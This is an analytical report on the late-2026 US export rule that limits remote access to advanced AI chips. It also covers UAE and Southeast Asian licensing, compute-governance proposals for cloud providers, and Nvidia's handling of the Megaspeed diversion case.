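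This is the least clear part of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" here, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. The firm also could not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator whose chips arrived lawfully and whose customers have stayed the same has neither exported the chips nor changed their use. In May 2026, BIS had also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using advanced chips they already had, if they otherwise followed the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The threat of losing future shipments may matter more than the legal uncertainty, since it gives any operator that expects to buy another generation of Nvidia chips a strong reason to apply.

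BIS was more lenient about shipments, allowing those already on their way on 19 November to continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can exceed the threshold without a licence if it provides the compute only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Online shops use them to choose what to show a customer, and social media companies to choose the next video. The exemption does not cover systems designed or used to generate new content.

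This exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, whereas most of the rule depends on who the customer is. It covers a large and fairly ordinary commercial use, but it requires much more of the provider. Companies train recommender systems on the same GPUs that train chatbots, and a provider generally can't see which kind a customer is training. BIS's definition uses the word "exclusively" twice, so a customer that ran one chatbot project on the side would seem to lose the exemption, and the provider might never notice. Unless the provider inspects the work, it has little to rely on except the customer's promise.

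### Five countries where most buyers need a licence

To counter smuggling, the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or for what. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP doesn't apply to these exports, and BIS has abolished the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. A Brazilian university that wanted a few servers would therefore probably need a licence even if it had no connection to China.

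Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with details of the products. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This exclusion does not extend to the worldwide control on access for covered companies, which Microsoft would still have to obey.

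The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If smugglers moved to a sixth country, BIS could therefore extend the requirement to it fairly quickly. The Commerce Department also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reported that the department's possible responses include import restrictions and placing companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters generally need a licence to sell to.

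### The United Arab Emirates

Lawyers' summaries of the rule differ on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where developers are building some very large data centres. Several mention only the five countries, but Holland & Knight add the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

The difference matters less than it seems, because a licence requirement was already in place. The details are in an earlier BIS rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). That rule, effective from 10 July 2026, moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. The move would have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, so BIS kept it for the UAE by name and then listed who could receive chips without a licence:

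- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Core42, its cloud business. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or to apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

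Everyone who will receive or use the chips must be on the list. If an approved company bought chips for a local firm that wasn't approved, the firm would still need a licence. Others can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

Holland & Knight probably describe the requirement as new because the July rule rested partly on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had been enforcing only for selected destinations. When BIS abolished the worldwide requirement in November, it had to name the UAE separately to keep requiring a licence there. The UAE rule is stricter for American companies than the Malaysian one. Any company headquartered in the United States qualifies for the Malaysian exclusion, but CoreWeave and Anthropic, for example, were not on the UAE list in July.

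Approval does not exempt G42 or Microsoft from the new control on remote access. BIS stated in July that approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which contains the controls on particular uses and users, and the new control is in that part. An approved company in Abu Dhabi can therefore import chips freely but still needs a licence to give covered companies remote access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

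### What BIS says has been illegal since 2023

The rule's introduction contains a claim about an earlier control that could affect companies more than some of the new requirements. In October 2023 BIS issued a control on sending advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Everyone agreed that it covered a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary that received chips itself. BIS now maintains that chips have always also been "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them indirectly, or if it is the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the total computing power.

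If that is right, anyone who knowingly supplied a data centre that mainly served Chinese customers after the control took effect in November 2023 needed a licence. Few would have applied for one. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they violated the requirement.

The 2023 control and the new one can apply to different data centres. Suppose a site with 10,000 B300s rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The company uses only a tenth of the site, so the 2023 control would not apply, but its rented chips total 54,000,000 TPP, more than four times the new threshold. If a site with 300 H100s rents 200 to the same company, the entire site is below the new threshold. But two-thirds of it serves a covered company, so on BIS's reading the site's supplier has needed a licence since 2023. Small providers with one big Chinese customer could therefore have problems under the 2023 control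 even though they are below the new threshold.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Lawyers writing in National Law Review go further and call the new reading retroactive. They point out that the 2023 control did not expressly mention providing computing power as a service. BIS then announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, including the parts on AI models that would have limited China's access to such services. Companies had reason to think renting was allowed, and many built businesses on it.

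Lawyers' advice to clients at the time supports this account. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) described the new licence requirement for chips going "to or for" covered companies as a way to stop them getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. BIS guidance from May 2026 still focused on the company receiving the chips and, according to Mondaq, confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence even if it is outside China.

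BIS has a case, because "for" ought to mean more than "to", or there would have been little reason to use it. A data centre that buys chips to fill a single Chinese customer's order, and gives that customer sole use of them, is acting much like a purchasing agent. But the argument weakens as the customer's share falls. The phrase "for an entity" does not imply a 50% threshold, and a supplier in 2024 had no obvious way to predict that BIS would later set one. A court could accept BIS's reading for exclusive use and still find it unfair to penalise a company whose Chinese customers used 55% of a site.

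### Whether BIS has the power

In 2009, BIS advised that its regulations did not cover computing services. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can depart from that advice without a change in the law. The firm argues that BIS now appears to be regulating the service itself, even when a foreign company provides it, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 may not give BIS that power.

BIS presents the rule as a condition on chips. It has long required licences for goods destined for a forbidden use, such as a missile programme, and it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On this view the 2009 advice still stands. A provider that wants American chips has to accept limits on their use, but it can serve any customer if it runs on hardware outside BIS's jurisdiction.

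This argument is more convincing for some parts of the rule than for others. Shipping a server is an export, and BIS has clear power to ask how the server will be used. A data centre that later changes its customers hasn't exported anything, though BIS can at least rely on the existing concept of a transfer within a country. The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to defend because it requires a licence from operators that may have changed nothing. A successful challenge to the deadline would not necessarily affect the licence requirement for new shipments.

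BIS's critics can also cite its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the power. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because an agency may ask Congress for clear authority simply to avoid a lawsuit over authority it believes it has.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but it had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale wrote about the rule. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it and win another vote in the House.

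The bill would probably settle the argument about BIS's authority, and BIS could also use it to extend its limits to data centres in the United States. The remote-access rule applies to exports and to changes inside foreign countries, so its text does not cover American data centres, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 B300s in Texas without triggering the rule, but a data centre in Toronto would trigger it by providing 223. US officials can investigate a provider in Texas more easily, but only if they know whom to look for, and the identity checks that BIS proposed in 2024 were meant to help with that. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to any item under its export regulations, which cover chips in the United States even before anyone exports them.

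## Safety conditions in rental law and contracts

Under the remote-access rule, a data centre in Japan needs a licence to rent 300 B300s to a Chinese company, whether the company plans to forecast the weather or train a chatbot. The rule would not stop a German company from renting the same machines to build a tool for breaking into computers.

A safety condition would apply to both companies, because it depends on what a tenant builds or how the tenant tests or uses it. Few such conditions are in force. Cloud providers still may not knowingly assist certain weapons work, and BIS's exemption for recommender systems depends on use. Providers must also detect and report child sexual abuse material under laws that Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent. None of these rules requires a provider to ask whether a tenant has tested its model for dangerous abilities. As late as September 2025, *Toward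 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) called the hardware behind advanced AI "largely unregulated". BIS has regulated more of it since then, mostly according to who the tenant is.

### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* is still the fullest proposal for safety conditions. Heim and colleagues wanted the law to make providers responsible for protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what tenants do, and enforcing the rules. They meant the scheme to apply only to developers of the most capable models, and they described it as a starting point for debate.

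Security matters because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model elsewhere, free of any conditions imposed on its developer. A provider controls who enters its building, which traffic crosses its network, and whether its machines have the latest security updates, but not how carefully a tenant's employees guard their passwords. Heim and colleagues thought that good practice by both provider and tenant would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggested compulsory security standards for providers that host leading models, similar to those for health and defence data.

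Record keeping would require little new work, because providers already collect most of the information for billing and maintenance. The records would help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer. Anonymised totals would show governments how much compute AI developers were using. A provider could keep the detailed records confidential until a law or a warrant required it to hand them over. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found about each kind of information.

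| Information | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the tenant is | The tenant can fake much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most compute the tenant could have used | Very hard to fake, but covers only one provider |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the tenant is probably training a model or running one | The tenant can disguise its work, probably at some cost in speed |
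| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, more precisely | Only some providers collect it |
| Code, data and training settings | What the tenant is building and how | Providers normally cannot look |

### Recognising a training run

A provider would have to interpret data on chip use and network traffic to verify what tenants do. A large training run in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The machines exchanged data with each other in regular patterns but had little contact with the internet, whereas a service that answers users' queries is in constant contact with it. Six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected this kind of data already to improve their services.

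Software can learn to recognise the patterns. In one line of research that the paper cites, classifiers identified AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise a job. Even 95% accuracy may be too low when few jobs need to be reported. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training runs that it must report. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on every type of job, it will flag about 50 jobs that don't need to be reported and 9 or 10 that do. The provider would have to question the tenants before it reported anyone, so Heim and colleagues suggested that tenants first declare what they were doing. The software would then only have to find declarations that looked wrong.

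A provider can measure how much compute a tenant uses more easily than it can identify what the compute is for. It can work out an upper limit from its bills and improve the estimate with counters on the chips or with power readings, although power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. The total alone can't show whether the tenant trained one large model or ten small ones. Traffic between machines helps distinguish these cases, because machines training the same model have to keep exchanging results.

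A tenant could also train a model partway with one provider and finish it with another, so that neither provider sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to measure how fast a tenant could compute as well as how much it had computed. A tenant with a cluster big enough for a reportable run would attract attention even if it left after a month. Measuring speed wouldn't catch a developer who divided a project among several small clusters from the start.

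Safety conditions depend mainly on facts that none of these measurements show, such as whether the training data contained genetic sequences that might help someone design a virus, or what the finished model can do. Many safety tests consist of asking the model questions, so they probably look like ordinary use from outside.

Confidential computing might let a tenant prove some of this. Chips such as the H100 contain a protected area that can produce proof of which program is running inside it. A developer could use it to show that it had run a particular test and what the score was, without revealing the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use. A regulator would still have to choose a good test, because proof that a developer ran a weak one would be of little use.

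### Acting on a violation

Heim and colleagues suggested that, besides closing accounts, providers could slow a tenant's access, reduce its share of the chips, hold a suspicious job for review, or charge a fine. They also wanted governments to set out when a developer may use compute on a given scale, with a way to appeal decisions and correct mistakes. The US orders then in force did not explicitly give the government power to make a provider stop a training run merely because the model might be dangerous later.

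The scheme would also separate enforcement from verification. A provider could cut off a tenant because of something a regulator or the police had discovered, even if it had found nothing unusual in its own records. I find this the most workable part of the scheme because a regulator could test the model and the provider would only have to obey an order.

 It would not need to understand the model at all.

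This arrangement depends on the provider's honesty. If a provider has invested in a developer, or is the same company, both gain from rapid progress and have a motive to file false reports together. Heim and colleagues pointed to the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. They proposed spot checks, whistleblower protection, and perhaps licences for providers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building some limits into the chips to rely less on providers. A chip might stop working after a set number of operations, or in a cluster above a certain size, without a new licence. They prefer limits on compute to limits based on a model's test results because tests can miss unforeseen dangers. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and they accept that regulators would have to revise the limits as developers learned to get more capability from less compute. They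 also concede that some of the hardware isn't ready.

### What California would have required

California nearly made some of these tasks compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a large "computing cluster". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

A cluster counted if it could train AI, had fast connections between its machines and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. President Biden's 2023 order had used the same figure. The bill didn't specify a number format, so the threshold equals about 51,000 H100s if the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers or about 101,000 if they use 16-bit numbers. Both are far above the 758 H100s that trigger BIS's remote-access rule.

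The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud compute. The operator needed written procedures to:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- confirm the information and repeat the assessment each time the customer came back for that much compute;
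- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- promptly shut down, if necessary, everything the customer was using to train or run its models.

Unlike BIS's 2024 proposal, the bill covered American customers as well as foreign ones. But it left unclear what "enough compute" meant, because it gave no time limit. Running at a third of their top 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take almost a year to perform 10^26 operations. An operator could reasonably have disagreed with the Attorney General about whether the bill covered a customer who rented those chips for two months.

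A California State Assembly committee analysis described the section as "know your customer" requirements, which was accurate except for the requirements to assess the customer's plans and to be able to shut down its work. The operator would not have had to check that a customer had tested its model or written a safety plan. The developer would have been responsible for the testing and the plan, and would also have needed an outside auditor every year from 2026.

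The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but didn't say when they had to do so. The developer had to describe in its safety plan when it would shut its model down, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an order. Each party's role matched the information it had. In an emergency, however, an operator would have had to decide for itself whether to shut a customer down before a court acted.

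Operators faced fairly small penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe 10% of the cost of its training compute, which would be at least $10 million for a covered model that had cost $100 million to train. For a provider with a contract worth billions, the risk of a court order would probably have mattered more than the fine.

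In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Governor Newsom noted that the bill covered companies supplying computing power as well as developers. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not revive SB 1047's duties on cluster operators. It is unclear whether any legislature enacted such duties in 2026.

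### Musk's condition on Anthropic

Private contracts can include safety conditions that no law requires. In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed by their efforts to make its AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could take back its compute if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the posts, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

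No public source confirms that this condition is in the contract. Euronews (2026) reported that the press release did not include it. The passage on the agreements in SpaceX's share prospectus, reproduced by Willison (2026), covers the compute, the payments and each side's right to cancel, but has no term about harm. Anthropic filed its own prospectus in October, and accounts of it in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mention no such term either. A prospectus only summarises a contract, so the full text could still include one. On the public evidence, the condition may be only a statement by Musk.

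SpaceX may hardly need a harm clause, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, and the published terms don't require a reason. Such a clause would matter mainly if SpaceX wanted to act before then or to cut Anthropic off at once. Musk has also mentioned a reason unrelated to safety for taking the compute back. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, he wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce.

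Even if the contract does contain the clause, the clause would differ from a regulation in several ways. One is that a regulation normally defines the harm, whereas Musk gave no definition. SB 1047, for example, listed "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from AI. Those incidents would count under SB 1047 only if they met its definition, but under Musk's wording SpaceX could argue that they already qualify.

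SpaceX, which would make the decision, also has a stake in the outcome. It develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, and could gain customers if Anthropic suddenly lost a large part of its compute. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, quoted the investor Gene Munster, who thought the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision", because Musk can change his mind. By July Musk was promising not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), but such a promise protects Anthropic much less than a contract term would.

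SpaceX also has a strong reason not to use such a clause. It depends on rent from Anthropic and Google, so it might overlook real harm to keep a tenant. Heim and colleagues worried about providers that were too close to their tenants to report them. SpaceX could instead become too harsh once it wants the chips for Grok. Either way, its decision would not depend much on how safe Anthropic's models were.

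A regulator can be biased too, but it usually has to give reasons, treat similar companies alike and defend its decision in court. Anthropic could sue SpaceX for breach of contract, though perhaps only after losing the hardware. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft seem to offer more protection. Infobae reported that those companies mostly cannot cancel unless a serious breach goes uncorrected, which implies that Anthropic would get a chance to fix the problem.

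### Publicly funded compute

A government that pays for compute can set conditions without passing a law for private providers. Heim and colleagues noted that governments can use national compute programmes to steer AI development by deciding who gets access. The European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers, the UK's AI Research Resource and India's subsidised GPUs all work partly this way.

The programmes differ in who can use them and what they charge. EuroHPC offers free time to European researchers and to start-ups and smaller companies with AI projects. The UK gives researchers free time on machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. India pays up to 40% of the cost when approved users, including start-ups, universities and government bodies, rent GPUs from private providers.

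Applicants generally have to describe their projects, so officials can ask about purpose and ethics before granting access. A commercial provider might lose customers by asking the same questions, but researchers with no other affordable source of compute have good reason to answer them. It is unclear whether any of the three programmes requires safety tests on the models users build, or checks afterwards that a project matched its description. The developers of the most capable models mostly use commercial compute, so even strict conditions on public machines would not apply to them.

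## How conditions are enforced through chip sellers and cloud providers

BIS seldom questions the tenants of a foreign data centre itself. It holds chip sellers liable, so the sellers question the data centre, which then has to question its tenants. The tenants know their own owners and plans best, but they face the least risk of being penalised by BIS.

| Company | What it risks | What it knows | What honest checks may cost it |
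|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | Large fines, prosecution | Its buyer, the order and whatever the data centre discloses | A sale |
| Data centre or provider | Fines, and its supply of new chips | Contracts, bills, usage and whatever tenants disclose | A tenant, and perhaps years of rent |
| Tenant | Its access to the compute | Its owners, its customers and what it is building | All its compute, if it admits to Chinese ownership |

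### What a seller risks

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, which BIS described as reflecting that maximum, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The company had shipped machines without a licence to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and then on to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List.

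Working through other companies offers little protection from export penalties. Exyte, a German engineering firm, paid $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate arranged for a local distributor to deliver parts to SMIC. BIS accused Exyte of "causing" the violations, though it had not delivered the parts itself, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*. Bosch, another German company, paid about $36 million because two of its subsidiaries had exported sensors and software to Huawei. Bosch had reported itself, and US prosecutors declined to charge it, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

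Sellers also need to keep checking customers after a sale. Lambda Research, an American software company, settled with BIS for $2 million in October 2026 because it had kept providing updates to a customer after BIS put that customer on the Entity List (The Legal 500, *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates*, 2026).

None of these cases concerned rented compute, and the remote-access rule is probably too new to have led to any penalties. But chip sellers can see that BIS has become more aggressive. Its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

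### Who asks, and who has to answer

In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A seller can judge the size of a site fairly well from the order and the power supply. It must now also learn who owns the site's customers, and it depends on the data centre for that information.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. Huang had an interest in stressing how little Nvidia could see, but a seller does lose sight of chips after the first sale or two.

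A data centre can find out more about who uses the chips than the chip seller can, but it also has more to lose by checking. Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A provider there may lose its best customer if it asks searching questions, but it risks losing its chip supply if it asks none. BIS can also penalise the provider, although it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets and could more easily cut off its supply of chips.

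A tenant that conceals its Chinese owners probably risks losing little more than its account and deposit. The provider is responsible for checking the tenant's answers, but it earns more if it finds nothing wrong.

### Nvidia's rules for its own customers

Nvidia began restricting its customers before BIS issued the rule. During 2026 it cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Tom's Hardware reports that this led more Chinese groups to lease compute.

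Unnamed people told the Financial Times that in the summer Nvidia instructed cloud companies to get at least 51% of their business from outside China. They said Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers gave the instruction verbally, and that it applied worldwide but only to new contracts. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this account.

Reports differ on what the 51% measures. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue, Tom's Hardware as a share of services, and *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) as a limit on the share of GPUs. The difference could matter when tenants pay different prices. If Chinese tenants rented 45% of a provider's GPUs and paid 50% more per GPU than other tenants, they would supply 55% of its revenue.

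By mid-November Nvidia also required providers in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence, its tracking system, if they wanted to be official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Huang told the Senate that the system helps detect and prevent smuggling, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The system may show that a chip has left its data centre, but it is unlikely to show who owns the company using the chip.

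Around the time BIS released the rule, Nvidia was warning buyers that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill still before the Senate, could expose them to legal risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The server makers Dell and Supermicro had told customers that Nvidia would not authorise their orders while it worked out how to comply. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* adds that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and that none of the three companies immediately commented.

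CNBC reported on the same day that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Stan notes that this policy was stricter than Nvidia's own limit. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, so it is unclear how many sellers had adopted the policy.

### Why sellers refuse more than the law requires

The remote-access rule lets a data centre in most countries rent up to 222 B300s to Chinese companies without a licence, but the sellers in CNBC's report do not allow any such rentals.

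A seller's profit on a doubtful order is usually small compared with the possible fine. If a server maker earns 5% on a $1 million order, it gains $50,000, but BIS could fine it $2 million. The order isn't worth taking if the chance of that maximum fine is above about 2.5%. A seller with a 50% margin could tolerate a chance of about 25%. This may help explain why some of Nvidia's resellers are stricter than Nvidia, if their margins are thinner.

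Sellers also struggle to know what would satisfy BIS, and a seller that can't get an answer is safer refusing the customer. The Thaiger reported that the Commerce Department had not issued clear guidance on how providers should apply for a licence, although the 90-day period for existing data centres had already begun. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), written before the rule came out, describes a department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry.

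A complete ban is also simpler to run. To use the allowance, a data centre would have to keep a running total, and the seller would have to trust that total. With a ban, the seller needs only a promise that there are no such tenants, although the promise is worth little unless the seller also checks who owns the tenants.

Nvidia's milder demand for 51% may reflect a different worry, since it would keep a provider's Chinese business below half, the point at which BIS now says the 2023 control begins to apply. Nvidia made the demand months before BIS published that reading, and it isn't clear whether Nvidia knew BIS's view at the time. Meeting the demand would not keep a large provider under the new rule's threshold. A data centre with 10,000 B300s could satisfy Nvidia while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which would put it at 22 times that threshold.

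Banks have reacted similarly to money-laundering laws. A bank may earn little from a business that sends migrants' wages abroad, yet face a heavy fine if one of that business's transfers is criminal. Some banks have closed the accounts of all such businesses instead of investigating each one, a practice known as de-risking. Honest customers lose their accounts, and some of the money moves to channels that investigators find harder to watch.

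De-risking by chip sellers could be harder to escape than de-risking by banks, because a business that one bank drops can try another, while most AI chips come from Nvidia. If no seller will supply data centres with Chinese tenants, few of those data centres will apply to BIS for a licence. Sales departments, rather than BIS, would then decide most cases in private, and a rejected data centre would have nowhere to appeal.

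### Objections from providers and from Beijing

A Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that Nvidia's demand would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly, and that it was hard to find enough customers who were neither Chinese nor in the United States. Providers have an interest in saying this, but the complaint is plausible for companies that built data centres largely to serve Chinese demand.

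Nvidia's public position is hard to reconcile with its private instruction. The company told the newspaper that American policy encouraged every cloud provider to use American infrastructure and to "win business everywhere they can".

Southeast Asian governments have mostly tried to keep their access to chips. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, promised to act against data centres that re-export chips and warned that new projects might never be finished without American approval. Malaysia's trade minister said companies that wanted to stay in the market had to follow the US rules, and Singapore planned to negotiate trusted access for its companies, according to The Thaiger.

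China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls. Its commerce ministry warned of damage to trade rules and chip supply chains, called for talks and hinted at retaliation, as The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports. But Beijing is also limiting the supply of Nvidia chips. It has withheld approval for large imports of the H200, which the United States licenses for China, and about 600,000 of them were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing therefore seems to object to the United States deciding what Chinese companies may use, as well as to the limits on chips.

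### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case where enforcement along the supply chain may have failed. It grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and in 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year. These details come from Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation published in October 2025.

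The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed had made the chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Sending them to China without a licence would have been illegal, but most companies thought that renting them out from Singapore or Malaysia was legal. BIS now disputes this for sites that mainly served Chinese companies.

Officials have confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed but no violation. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS officers visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department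 then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments have not disclosed any charges.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, conceded at the Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, re-exported hardware, and the country's prime minister has said there is no evidence that any left. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

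Even if Megaspeed did nothing illegal, the checks before the sale look weak. The company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, an AI-assisted compilation of news reports. A sudden $2 billion order from a small company with Chinese origins gives a seller obvious reason to ask who is paying and who will use the chips.

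Alibaba may have had influence over Megaspeed as a lender. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024, and that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security. The Financial Times also reported that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. A check of shareholders alone could miss such influence. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted controlled chips.

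After inspectors in a later check failed to get access to some shipments, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list, according to Huang. Yet five months later, in November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified that he could not remember when he learned of the listing and had only just learned the details behind it, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

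Brian Mast, one of the lawmakers who questioned Teter in private, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company making chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

BIS added Megaspeed, along with Apex and other companies linked to Megaspeed, to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained ten days earlier that the Commerce Department still hadn't acted.

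Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Megaspeed's listing would have much effect. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most Nvidia chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will refuse Megaspeed's license applications by default instead of judging them case by case. This seems right for advanced chips, so leaving out Footnote 4 probably matters more for weaker ones.

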